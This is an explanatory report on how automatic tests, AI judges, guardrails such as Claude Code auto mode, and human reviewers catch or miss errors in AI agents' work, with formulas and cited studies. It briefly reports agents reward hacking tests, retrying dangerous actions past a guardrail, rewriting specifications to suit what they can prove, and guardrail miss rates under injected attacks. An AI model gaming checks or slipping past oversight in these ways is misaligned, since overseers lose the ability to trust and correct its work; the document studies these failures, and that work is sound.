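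The early successes on the Remote Labor Index were mostly in audio, image generation, report writing and data retrieval. The agents had separate tools for generating images and speech, so in some of these projects a tool could do the central step even though the agent could not have programmed it. Success may therefore depend on whether the agent has a dependable way to do the hardest step, by code or otherwise. The smaller gains in older code repositories suggest that the agent's working environment matters too.

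Quick feedback may give agents an advantage in software, where they can run their code and see whether it fails. The Center for AI Safety had a second agent criticise each freelance project so that the first could revise it, and reports that this improved the results, but not by how much. But feedback helps only if the agent can interpret it. A person playtesting a real-time video game sees immediately when something is wrong, but agents still cannot do this job. Feedback can also be misleading, since a program can run without an error message and still add up the wrong column. None of these studies varied the speed of feedback while keeping the task the same, so the effect of speed alone is unknown.

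Quick checks can raise the share of errors caught, but they don't make the agent itself faster or more accurate. How long a check takes depends on the error as much as on the task. A reviewer can catch a corrupt video by opening the file, but catching an invented figure from a scanned bill requires reading the bill again, which is most of the original job. Looking up a legal citation takes minutes, but the invented cases reached the courts because nobody looked them up.

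Checking is hard to automate for the same work that agents do badly. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the freelance projects and adjusted it until its overall pass rate on earlier models matched that of the human evaluators. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human evaluators accepted 6.25%. People would therefore have rejected at least 65% of the projects it passed ((17.9 − 6.25) / 17.9). The Center attributes this to the judge's weakness at operating professional software. Agents share that weakness, which is one reason they fail at the projects.

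## How many errors do automatic checks catch?

The Center for AI Safety's AI judge rejected most of the bad freelance projects, but people would also have rejected most of the projects it passed. Of GPT-5.5's projects, 93.75% were unacceptable and the judge passed only 17.9%, so it must have rejected at least 81% of the unacceptable ones. Acceptable projects were so rare that the few unacceptable ones it passed still outnumbered them.

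The result of a check therefore depends on how much of the incoming work is faulty. Suppose 20% of an agent's outputs are faulty, and a check passes 95% of the good ones and 30% of the faulty ones. The 30% is the false pass rate, f. For a single check it equals 1 − d, the miss rate in the formula for escaped errors. If g is the share of good outputs that pass, then

faulty share of accepted outputs = e × f / (e × f + (1 − e) × g)

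Of 1,000 outputs, the check passes 60 of the 200 faulty ones and 760 of the 800 good ones, so 7.3% of the accepted outputs are faulty (60 / 820). It also rejects 40 good outputs, which somebody has to redo or recover.

| Faulty before checking | Checks | Accepted per 1,000 | Faulty share of accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | One | 820 | 7.3% |
| 20% | Two, with independent mistakes | 740 | 2.4% |
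| 20% | Two, with identical mistakes | 820 | 7.3% |
| 90% | One | 365 | 74% |
| 90% | Two, with independent mistakes | 171 | 47% |

A second check of equal quality cuts the share of accepted outputs that are faulty to 2.4% if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first, but changes nothing if both make the same mistakes. On a hard task, where 90% of attempts are faulty, 74% of the outputs that a single check of the same quality accepts are faulty.

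### Retrying until the work passes

Many agents use a check to decide when to stop. They run the tests, revise the work if it fails and hand it over once it passes. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed that repeated attempts can't push accuracy past a ceiling if the check sometimes accepts faulty work. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact formula for independent attempts at one task. If a is the chance that an attempt is both correct and accepted, and s is the chance that it is accepted at all, then after m attempts

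chance of having a correct accepted output = (a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^m)

More attempts bring the second factor closer to 1 but don't change a/s. For the hard task, a is 0.095 and s is 0.365, so the maximum is 26%.

| Attempts allowed | Correct output accepted | Faulty output accepted | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 27.0% | 63.5% |
| 3 | 19.4% | 55.0% | 25.6% |
| 10 | 25.7% | 73.2% | 1.1% |
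| No limit | 26.0% | 74.0% | 0% |

Retrying makes a correct result more likely, but it also turns most cases that would have had no result into cases with a wrong one. When there is no result, the user at least knows that the task is unfinished.

When an agent's tasks vary in difficulty, outputs that pass a check only after several attempts are more likely to be faulty than those that pass at once. Suppose half of the tasks are ordinary (20% of attempts faulty) and half are hard (90% faulty). Among outputs accepted on the first attempt, 28% are faulty. Most of the ordinary tasks are then finished and the remaining tasks are mostly hard, so the faulty share rises to 48% for outputs accepted on the second attempt and 64% for those accepted on the third. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports this pattern in mathematical reasoning, where human experts re-examined accepted answers and found more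 of them wrong when the model had needed more attempts.

This limits how many times it is worth retrying, even if computing is free. If a correct output has a value of 1 and a faulty one does harm of C, another attempt is worthwhile only while the faulty share of accepted outputs is below 1/(1 + C). In the example, an agent that can't tell ordinary tasks from hard ones should stop after two attempts if C is 1, stop after one if C is 2, and not attempt the tasks at all if C is 4.

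Stroebl and colleagues measured the best number of attempts on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. They used the original tests as the check and a much larger set to decide which programs were correct. With C at 4, the best number was five or fewer for all four models in the main comparison. For some models the faulty share rose only slowly with more attempts, so many more attempts were worthwhile at lower values of C. The figure of five does not transfer to current agents, because the models date from 2024 or earlier and the problems are tiny. The ceiling still applies to any check with false passes.

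*Give Up to Get More* (2026) found that models wrote longer outputs for inputs they rarely solved, so concentrating attempts on the solvable inputs also saved computing.

### Tests

A software test runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with expected ones, so it can miss errors that occur only on other inputs. In one HumanEval problem, a program had to return the positive numbers from a list. One faulty solution turned decimals into whole numbers but passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

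The share of wrong programs that a set of tests catches depends on which model wrote them. Iyengar compared 17 models on the same HumanEval tests, and the catch rate ranged from 98.5% for Vicuna-7B, an early open model, down to 69% for the much stronger GPT-4o. Stronger models may make subtler mistakes, or they may fail mainly on the problems with the weakest tests.

A hypothetical example shows the effect. In it, the tests pass every correct program, and 90% of the weak model's programs are faulty, compared with 10% of the strong model's.

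| Per 1,000 programs | Faulty | Faulty but accepted | All accepted | Faulty share of accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model (f = 1.5%) | 900 | 13.5 | 113.5 | 12% |
| Strong model (f = 31%) | 100 | 31 | 931 | 3.3% |

The strong model makes a ninth as many errors, yet more than twice as many get past the checks. Each accepted program is still less likely to be faulty, because the strong model produces far more good ones. A team that moves to a better model should therefore measure its catch rate again.

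Tests also leave out much of what a project's maintainers look for. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches, of which 265 had passed the tests. The patches were attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues that grades each patch by running tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

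The maintainers would have declined to merge roughly half of the patches that passed the benchmark's automatic checks, even after METR adjusted for inconsistent reviewing. The adjustment was large because the maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written patches that METR resubmitted, all of which the projects had previously merged. After the adjustment, the benchmark's scores were on average 24 percentage points higher than the maintainers' merge rates.

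The maintainers rejected some patches for poor style and others because they broke other code or did not fix the problem, so "half" is not a defect rate. Unlike human contributors, the agents had only one attempt and could not respond to comments. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so later models may do better.

Tests can also reject good work. In METR's small sample of patches that had failed the tests, this happened on only one of 27 issues, but OpenAI found more problems in SWE-bench Verified. Bhati reports that OpenAI audited 138 tasks that one leading model did not consistently solve, and found material faults in the tests or instructions of 59.4% of them. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark. The share could be much lower among the tasks that OpenAI did not audit, since the model usually solved those. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer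 measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended abandoning the benchmark, partly because models could have seen its problems in training.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement, and the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Then OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken too, and withdrew the recommendation. Some tests required details that the instructions never mentioned, so a correct solution could fail. Others covered so little of the requested feature that an incomplete solution could pass. Reviewers looked closely only at the 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged, so they would have missed any broken tasks the filter missed.

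These faults affect any error rate calculated from test results. Suppose 20% of the work is faulty, and the tests reject 5% of good work and pass 30% of faulty work. The tests then fail 18% of all the work, which is close to the true error rate only because the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out. If the true error rate fell to 2%, the tests would still fail 6.3% of the work, and most of those failures would be false alarms.

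### Tests that agents write, and checks on data

Agents can write both code and tests, but more tests do not necessarily catch more faults. Bhati describes an experiment in which telling agents to write more or fewer tests did not significantly change how many problems they solved. Many of the tests showed the agents what the program did without strictly comparing it with what the program should have done. An agent that misreads an instruction is also likely to repeat the misreading in both the program and its test, so the test may miss the error.

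Meta reduced the number of useless tests by filtering them automatically before showing them to engineers. Bhati reports that in a trial at Instagram, 75% of the generated tests could be built, 57% passed reliably and 25% covered code that existing tests had missed. In wider trials, engineers accepted 73% of the tests that Meta's system recommended. None of these figures measures how many faults the tests caught.

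An agent may also find a way to pass the test without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. In SWE-Marathon, a benchmark of very long software tasks, 13.8% of runs showed this behaviour. A false pass rate measured on honest mistakes would probably be too low for such cases, because the agent is searching for gaps in the test.

Some checks work without knowing the correct output in advance. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (Khurana, 2026) describes a system in which agents build programs that clean, join and summarise tables. The system runs each new program on 10 rows, then 100, then 1,000, before running it on all the data. Fixed rules raise an alarm if the number of rows jumps or falls suddenly or if many values go missing.

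| Kind of failure | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty code | The program stops with an error | A trial run in an isolated environment |
| Wrong operation | A missing filter or a mismatched column | Small samples and rules about each column |
| Damaged data | A step silently drops most of the rows | Limits on changes in row counts and missing values |
| Bad plan | One step for a job that must join several sources | A return to the planning stage |

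The rules would catch a filter that silently deleted 95% of the rows, but not a program that added up last year's sales instead of this year's, if both columns had the right format and a plausible range. Khurana therefore does not claim that the system guarantees a correct result when there is no known answer to compare it with. The same limit applies to automatic checks on invoices, forms and reports, which can confirm that a total matches its parts but not that the parts came from the right document.

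### Formal proof

A formal proof checker compares each step of a proof with the rules of a logical system. Lean is a widely used checker for mathematics, and similar tools can prove that a program meets its specification, a precise description of what the program should do. Unlike a test, a proof covers every input that the specification allows.

Stroebl and colleagues assume that proof checkers have no false passes, so f is 0 in the formula and every accepted output is correct, whatever the agent's error rate. Retrying is then safe too, because failed attempts take time and computing but do not add errors. With a 90% error rate and a checker that accepts 95% of good proofs, 30 attempts would yield an accepted, correct proof 95% of the time (1 − 0.905^30).

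This guarantee covers only the statement the agent proved. A checker can't establish whether that statement means what the user wanted. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because an empty list is in order. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input.

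Wrong specifications can make up a larger share of accepted work than of original tasks, because a mistake often makes a statement easier to prove. Suppose 3 of 100 specifications are wrong in this way. If an agent proves all 3 and only 30 of the 97 correct ones, 9% of its accepted proofs (3 / 33) establish the wrong thing. A person who reads the specifications can find such mistakes without reading the proofs, which are usually much longer. The risk grows if the agent writes the specification itself, because it can then change the problem into one it can solve.

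Most office work has no formal specification. Nobody can write down in logic what makes a job advertisement attractive or a legal argument persuasive, but a program can still check parts of the work, such as a calculation in an appendix.

### A second model as reviewer

A language model can review work that no test or proof covers, such as a report or the design of a program. It compares the work with the instructions, any other material it receives and what it learned in training. Without the source documents, it can't tell that a plausible figure is invented.

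A reviewing model can accept many wrong answers even when it has all the material it needs. Iyengar analysed the verdicts of eight AI judges on answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The answers came from Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from 2024. On average, a judge accepted 93% of the correct answers and 51% of the wrong ones. At those rates, if 20% of the answers judged were wrong, about 12% of the accepted ones would still be wrong.

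The judges also tended to accept the same wrong answers. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. If the judges had made their mistakes independently at the same average rate, that share would have been only about 15%. Taking a majority of nine verdicts instead of one raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 51% to 53% and did not noticeably improve the final results.

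The same judges were more useful on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Using nine verdicts cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and slightly raised the acceptance of correct ones. When the judges chose among 16 attempts at each question, the extra verdicts raised the share of correct final answers by 3.3 percentage points. As when models vote on answers, a majority verdict can make results worse where most judges are wrong. A team can find out whether most judges are wrong by having people grade a sample of the work, but not by counting how often the judges agree.

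AI judges can also overrate another automatic check. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, AI judges found fewer false passes among the accepted answers than human experts did. A firm that uses one model to audit another's checks could therefore overestimate how many errors those checks catch.

OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro compared AI and human reviewers on the more practical job of finding faults in the benchmark's tasks. Investigator agents could run the tests and read the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision on their findings. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task.

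| | Investigator agents with a researcher | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks judged broken | 200 (27.4%) | 249 (34.1%) |
| Tests too weak to catch incomplete work | 4.1% of tasks | 9.4% of tasks |

The second row counts only tasks where weak tests were the main complaint. The agents found fewer than half as many of these cases as the engineers did, and weak tests are the fault that matters most for escaped errors. However, the engineers' judgements are not a perfect standard, and the two reviews were not fully independent because the engineers could consult the automatic analysis after forming their own view.

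Reviewers can also cause losses by rejecting good work. In another of Iyengar's comparisons, a coding agent fixed 32.5% of the issues on SWE-bench Verified with one attempt each. Filtering its patches through an AI reviewer lowered this to 25.1%, because the reviewer rejected nearly a quarter of the correct patches and the agent had no second attempt. A strict reviewer became worthwhile with four or more attempts per issue, because when it rejected a good patch, the agent had often produced another.

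Bhati asks what independent evidence remains when one model writes a change and another approves it. This already matters at the company with the productivity target, where automated review has replaced much of the human review. He recommends combining different kinds of check, such as tests, static analysis and security scans, and using more of them on risky changes. These checks are less likely to miss the same errors than two language models that read the same text, but tests and an AI reviewer can still miss the same error if both are based on the same mistaken description of the task.

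### Guardrails on risky actions

Tests and reviewers usually examine finished work, but a guardrail often has to judge an action without knowing how the rest of the task will turn out. One of the best-documented guardrails is auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how auto mode replaces most requests for the user's permission.

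In auto mode, an agent can read files, and edit files inside the project, without approval. For riskier actions, such as deleting data or sending it elsewhere, a language model compares the proposed action with the user's messages and a list of more than 20 rules about what to block. The model doesn't receive the agent's explanations, because a persuasive one could lead it to approve something harmful, or the results of earlier actions, which might contain an attacker's instructions. Without this information, if the agent cancels "job abc123", the model can't check whether the agent looked up the right job or made up the ID.

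The guardrail works in two stages. A fast filter errs on the side of blocking, and a slower stage rechecks whatever the filter blocked.

| Test set | Measure | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

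The 17% miss rate is the most relevant figure for an agent's honest mistakes, but it is based on only about nine missed actions, and its 95% confidence interval is roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the guardrail recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" does not authorize overwriting the project's history.

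At these rates, if one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the full guardrail would block about 8 of the 10 dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones in every 10,000, so five out of six alarms would be false. The fast filter alone would stop about one more dangerous action but would raise roughly 800 more false alarms.

Retrying can weaken a guardrail, just as it weakens a test. After a block, Claude Code tells the agent to look for a safer method, and it stops the agent after three blocks in a row. If an agent proposed three dangerous versions of the same action, and each had an independent 17% chance of passing, at least one would pass 43% of the time (1 − 0.83³). The true figure should be lower, because the guardrail would probably treat similar versions alike and most agents would switch to a safer method.

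Anthropic later strengthened the guardrail and published new figures in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). To test it, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic made changes in response to the first results, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had never received some of the attacks in the second test, so the improvement did not come only from recognising known examples.

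In a separate study, 1,053 paid testers each received one request to approve a clearly dangerous command. The guardrail blocked 937 of these and the testers blocked 143. The testers stopped only 6 of the 116 that the guardrail let through, so using both would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the guardrail's, they would have stopped about 16 of the 116. The testers worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, which may have made them less careful.

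Anthropic also commissioned a test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. No attack succeeded against the three Claude models running in auto mode. This is weak evidence that the guardrail works, because attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even without it.

*Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, from besthub.dev, describes a stress test with a much less favourable result. The testers wrote 128 scenarios that differed in how risky an action was and how much it could affect, among other things. Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 actions it should have blocked, a miss rate of 81%. It also blocked 22 of the 111 actions it should have allowed.

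Part of the gap between 81% and Anthropic's 17% comes from actions that never reach the guardrail's language model, such as edits to files inside the project. But the miss rate was still 70% among the kinds of action that the model does examine. The 81% comes from artificial scenarios and a version of the guardrail from before the August 2026 figures. Another Claude model, with human verification, decided which actions the guardrail should have blocked. Neither 81% nor 17% predicts the miss rate in ordinary use, since each was measured on a particular selection of actions. To find its own rate, a firm would need to collect the actions its agents propose, including those the guardrail lets through, have people decide which ones to block, and compare those decisions with the guardrail's.

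## What happens to human review when output multiplies?

Many teams rely on a human reviewer to catch errors that automatic checks miss. Agents can multiply the work that reaches the reviewer, who still has the same number of hours. The reviewer can then catch a smaller share of the errors because they review less of the work, miss more errors in each piece, or both.

### When work arrives faster than a person can review it

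Suppose one reviewer can handle an average of 10 items a day, and both the arrival times and the length of each review vary at random. In the standard queueing model, the mean time in days from an item's arrival to the end of its review is

1 / (10 − items arriving per day)

| Items arriving per day | Mean time to clear an item |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 days |
| 8 | Half a day |
| 9 | 1 day |
| 9.5 | 2 days |
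| 9.9 | 10 days |
| 10 or more | No limit, because the queue keeps growing |

When arrivals rise 19%, from 8 items a day to 9.5, each item takes four times as long to clear, because a reviewer with almost no spare time has little chance to catch up after a busy spell. If tiredness then cut the reviewer's pace from 10 items a day to 9.6, the mean time to clear an item would rise from 2 days to 10. At 12 arrivals a day, even a reviewer who kept up the pace of 10 would fall behind by two items a day, and 100 items would be waiting after 50 working days.

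The team then has to add reviewers, slow the agents down, skip some items or read each one less closely. Adding reviewers works only while hiring keeps up with the load. Naito shows that if the reviewing load grows by a fixed percentage each year and capacity grows by a fixed amount, the load eventually exceeds capacity. If the load grows 30% a year, doubling a fixed reviewing staff delays this by only 2.6 years (ln 2 / ln 1.3).

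Whether skipping some items or skimming all of them does less harm depends on how quickly a reviewer finds faults. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) assumes that the first minutes of checking reveal the obvious errors, while deeper checks, such as redoing a calculation or consulting an expert, take more and more effort. Suppose a full review catches 80% of faulty items, the first half of it catches 60%, and twice as many items arrive as the reviewer can read in full. Fully reviewing every second item would catch 40% of the faulty ones, and skimming them all would catch 60%. But the faults that skimming misses are the ones that take expertise to see, and they may also do the most harm.

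Gan gives a formula for the share of work that gets any check when people skip what they can't reach:

checked share = m + (1 − m) × V / (κG)

Here m is the share of items that a program can check, V is the human capacity for checking, κ is the capacity that each remaining item needs, and G is the number of items. The formula applies when human capacity falls short (V < κG). If programs check 20% of the work and people have half the capacity they need for the rest, the checked share is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.6. If the volume doubles and human capacity stays the same, the checked share falls to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25, or 0.4. If a program can check everything, m is 1 and the checked share stays at 100% however much the agents produce.

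The formula covers only how much work gets checked, but adding a catch rate gives the elasticity of escaped errors with respect to volume. If a check by a person or a program stops 80% of the faulty items it covers, the overall catch rate is 48% when 60% of the work is checked and 32% when 40% is. Doubling the volume therefore multiplies escaped errors by 2.6 (2 × 0.68 / 0.52), an elasticity of about 1.4. A second doubling multiplies them by 2.2, an elasticity of about 1.2. The elasticity moves back towards 1 as volume grows because the share of work that people check has less room to fall. The largest proportional increase in escaped errors comes early, when a team that used to review most of its work first exceeds its capacity.

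### How much human review the extra code gets

The share of PRs with any human review fell from 89% to 68% at the company with the productivity target, but that is only one firm. Two studies of public GitHub projects cover many more developers, and at first sight their findings seem to conflict.

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) examined 2,135 repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared early 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months to June 2026. They counted a pull request as reviewed if a person other than its author submitted a formal review within eight weeks. They also counted reviewers' comments on particular lines of code.

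The researchers identified AI use from traces left by the tools, such as a signature in the description of a change. These traces appeared in 17% of PRs by the spring of 2026, and the true share is higher because many tools leave none. The researchers use the term "fleet operators" for a separate group of 42 accounts that merged at least 300 PRs in one of the quarters studied. Such volumes suggest automation, but the researchers did not check whether these accounts used AI.

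| Merged PRs | Reviewed by a person, early 2024 | Reviewed, June 2026 | Reviewed, June 2026, weighted by contributors | Comments per 1,000 lines, early 2024 | Comments per 1,000 lines, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI detected | 77% | 79% | 78% | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| AI detected | | 71% | 78% | | 1.4 |
| Fleet operators | 49% | 20% | 44% | 1.8 | 0.8 |

The gap of about 8 percentage points between the review rates of AI and other PRs comes from counting every PR equally, which lets a few very busy repositories dominate the result. The gap disappears when each repository counts in proportion to its number of regular contributors. A typical contributor therefore works on a project that reviews AI code as often as other code, while some busy projects with few contributors review it less often.

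Weighting also removes the fall among the fleet operators, whose weighted review rate was already between 37% and 45% in early 2024. In the 332 repositories active throughout, people reviewed 44% of these operators' PRs in June 2026, though the rate had dipped to 29% in February. Much of the drop to 20% must therefore come from projects that were new or nearly inactive in 2024.

Comments per line fell under every method of averaging that the researchers tried, but the fall overstates the loss of attention to each PR. Reviewers seem to give each PR slightly less attention than before and to spread it over much more code. The researchers' figures imply that the average reviewed PR without detected AI grew from about 370 changed lines to 600, while comments on it fell by a quarter, from about 1.45 to 1.1. Reviewed AI PRs also got about 1.1 comments each and had fewer per line only because they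 were longer. The line counts include program-generated files, which nobody would normally read.

For all the groups combined, the share of merged PRs with a human review fell from 76% to 68%. The number of merged PRs in the sample also tripled, so the number with no human review quadrupled, from about 4,000 a month to 16,000. Part of this growth is because more repositories were active in 2026.

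Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026), in *On Autopilot?*, found far less review. They compared PRs that involved one of five coding agents with PRs that people opened without one, in the same popular projects over the same months. They counted a PR as having no outside feedback if nobody except its creator and AI bots had commented on or reviewed it.

| Who opened the merged PR | Number | No outside feedback | Mean time to merge |
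|---|---|---|---|
| A person without an agent | 140,042 | 19.8% | 3.1 days |
| A person working with an agent | 19,263 | 79.0% | 0.4 days |
| An agent's own account | 4,751 | 1.7% | 2.4 days |

The definition explains much of the contrast between the last two rows. When an agent opens a PR from its own account, a single comment from the person who gave it the task counts as outside feedback. When that person opens the PR themselves, their check of the agent's code leaves no record. The 79.0% therefore refers to PRs on which no second person left a comment or review, though someone may still have read the code.

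People with no earlier code in the project received the least feedback. When they used an agent, 87% of their merged PRs received no feedback, compared with 23% for similar newcomers who worked without one. Somebody with permission still had to merge these PRs and may have read them first. Gao and colleagues suspect that agents mostly did small, easy tasks, but they did not examine the tasks. They also did not link usernames belonging to the same person, so some of the "newcomers" may be established developers.

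The two studies differ in more than their definitions. Bodkin and colleagues put the most prolific accounts in a separate group and counted PRs from agents' own accounts as AI PRs, and both choices raise the review rate for AI code. The projects they studied also belong to AI organisations, many of them with paid staff. Neither study measured defects, so the missing reviews don't directly show how many errors got through.

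### How many faults a careful reviewer finds

Reviewing an agent's work is hard even with enough time. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies with 12 people each, all employees of a large technology firm. The agent in the studies, Magentic-UI, operates a web browser and shows its user screenshots and a written record of its steps.

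In the first study, participants used the agent themselves. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and ten of the twelve final answers were wrong. In six cases the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer.

The second study tested three ways of summarising the agent's work. Participants recognised wrong answers as wrong 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% of the time with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, so the comparison is rough. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake because a sensible plan looks the same whether or not the agent carried it out properly.

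In the third study, the researchers built the list of requirements into a new interface and compared it with the original. Each participant judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and had about five minutes for each.

| | Original interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Mean time to spot a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
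| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The counts in the second row are calculated from the accuracy figures. With either interface, participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers, or 54% (95% interval roughly 35% to 72%). The new interface helped them work faster but made them more confident in their mistakes. One reason may be that it marked requirements as met whenever the agent had recorded them as met. A green tick could therefore repeat the agent's error, just as a test written by an agent can repeat its misreading of an instruction.

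These participants judged one answer at a time and had no other work to do. People do much worse when a check interrupts another task. In Anthropic's test of Claude Code, paid testers stopped only 14% of the clearly dangerous commands. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but neither figure supports assuming that a person will catch nearly everything.

### Why attention falls as agents improve

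People tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when they have the evidence to reject it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. *The Institutional Window* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which inexperienced readers' share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% when they saw AI suggestions. A drop that large makes sense only if the suggestions were wrong, so it measures how often people follow bad advice rather than AI's overall effect on their accuracy.

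Rare faults make the problem worse. Half of the answers in the Magentic-UI study were wrong, so a participant who looked for faults soon found one. If only 2% were wrong and the reviewer still caught 54% of those, the reviewer would find one fault in about 93 answers, which is around six hours of reading at four minutes each. Naito cites research showing that people check less when errors are rare and miss a disproportionate share of them, so the catch rate would fall below 54% as the agent improved. Tiredness would lower it further, though none of these experiments followed reviewers through a full working day.

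Naito describes evidence of how time pressure affects human review outside AI. In patent offices, a promotion reduces the hours an examiner may spend on each application. After promotion, examiners search less and grant more patents, and fewer of those patents are valid. These examiners are presumably at least as skilled as before, so the evidence suggests that the shorter time causes the decline. It also suggests that hurried reviewers tend to err toward approval.

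Skill may fade too. If people learn mainly by diagnosing an AI's failures, a reliable AI gives them little practice. *The Institutional Window* calculates the share of cases that people must actively work on to keep their skill constant as

γ / (φπ + γ)

where π is the AI's failure rate, φ is the skill gained by working through a failure, and γ is the skill lost on a case the person merely waves through. If φ is ten times γ, the share is 50% when the AI fails on 10% of cases and 91% when it fails on 1%. Checking correct work may also teach something, which lowers these figures, but the share still rises as the AI improves unless correct work teaches as much as failures do. The formula is theoretical. There is some experimental support for its premise: Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised trials by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in which developers who used AI with an unfamiliar programming library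 became worse at reading and debugging code.

Gan predicts a slower version of the same problem. Senior reviewers learned to judge work by doing it when they were junior. If firms give that work to agents instead of hiring juniors, the supply of good reviewers will shrink, but only when those juniors would have become senior. Gan has not tested this prediction, and current data could not yet confirm it because of the delay.

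### What it costs to keep a reviewer alert

A reviewer may also decide that checking isn't worth the effort. As an AI's errors become rarer, paying people to look for them becomes more expensive. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this problem the human-AI contracting paradox. According to *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, Wharton's summary of their research, a firm may rationally respond by delaying the AI, accepting its occasional failures, or even choosing a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged.

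A simple example shows how this works. Suppose a thorough check costs the reviewer $1 worth of effort and always finds the fault, and the firm pays a bonus for each correct piece of work. The check changes the result only if the AI was wrong, which happens with probability p. It is therefore worth the reviewer's effort only if

p × bonus ≥ $1

If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, the bonus must be at least $10. At 1% it must be $100, and at 0.1% it must be $1,000. The firm pays this on every correct piece, including those the AI got right before review. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that whenever pay is a linear function of accuracy, the payment grows at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate. More elaborate bonus schemes can slow this growth but not stop it. Random spot checks don't avoid the problem if the firm pays only for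 accuracy on the checked pieces.

The proof assumes that pay can never be negative. A firm that could fine a reviewer $100 for each missed fault would create the same incentive at p = 1% and would rarely collect the fine. Real reviewers face something like a fine, because they can lose a job, a licence or a reputation. But the necessary penalty also grows as 1/p, and few employees could pay a large one. Many people also check carefully out of professional pride, which the model leaves out. The result applies most strongly to casual workers on piece rates, such as people who label data for AI companies, and less to a surgeon or an auditor.

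Yin and colleagues propose planting faults and paying reviewers for the ones they find. If the firm plants a fault in 5% of the pieces and pays $20 for each one found, a check is worth $1 to the reviewer however accurate the AI is. The bonuses cost the firm about $1 per piece, compared with $100 in the earlier scheme at p = 1%. The firm can also estimate the catch rate from the share of planted faults that reviewers find. The scheme works only if reviewers can't tell planted faults from real ones, and the firm has to remove any planted faults they miss.

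### Does approval become a formality?

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, argue that human approval becomes meaningless beyond some volume of output. They compare the rate at which agents produce decisions that need approval (G) with the rate at which a person can understand them (H). While G is below H, the person who approves a change also understands it. Once G exceeds H by a large enough factor, the reviewer has too little time to understand each decision. The reviewer still approves changes, but relies on signals such as passing automated tests. They call this a responsibility vacuum, in which nobody has both the authority to approve a change and an understanding of it.

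Romanchuk and Bondar's argument assumes that each change needs its own human approval, that nobody is responsible for changes as a group, and that managers value speed over thorough checking. They also claim that more automated tests make matters worse, because reviewers with little time will look at the test results instead of the code. They offer no data and don't estimate the threshold.

The records partly support this. At the company with the productivity target, the share of human-reviewed PRs that people approved without a written comment rose from about 56% to 70%. Automated review spread there over the same period, as the argument about automatic tests predicts, but the growth in volume could have caused both changes. Bodkin and colleagues also quote OpenAI researchers who say they hardly look at the code any more.

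Other evidence fits less well. Romanchuk and Bondar predict that reviewers will keep approving changes but abruptly stop understanding them. Comments per reviewed PR in the public AI projects fell by only about a quarter in more than two years, which looks gradual, although an average could hide a sudden collapse in some teams. The argument also assumes that a person must approve every change, but the company let far more PRs through with no human review, and by June 2026 four in five of the fleet operators' PRs had none. Dropping that requirement is one of the ways Romanchuk and Bondar list to avoid the problem, along with slowing the agents and making someone responsible for whole batches of changes.

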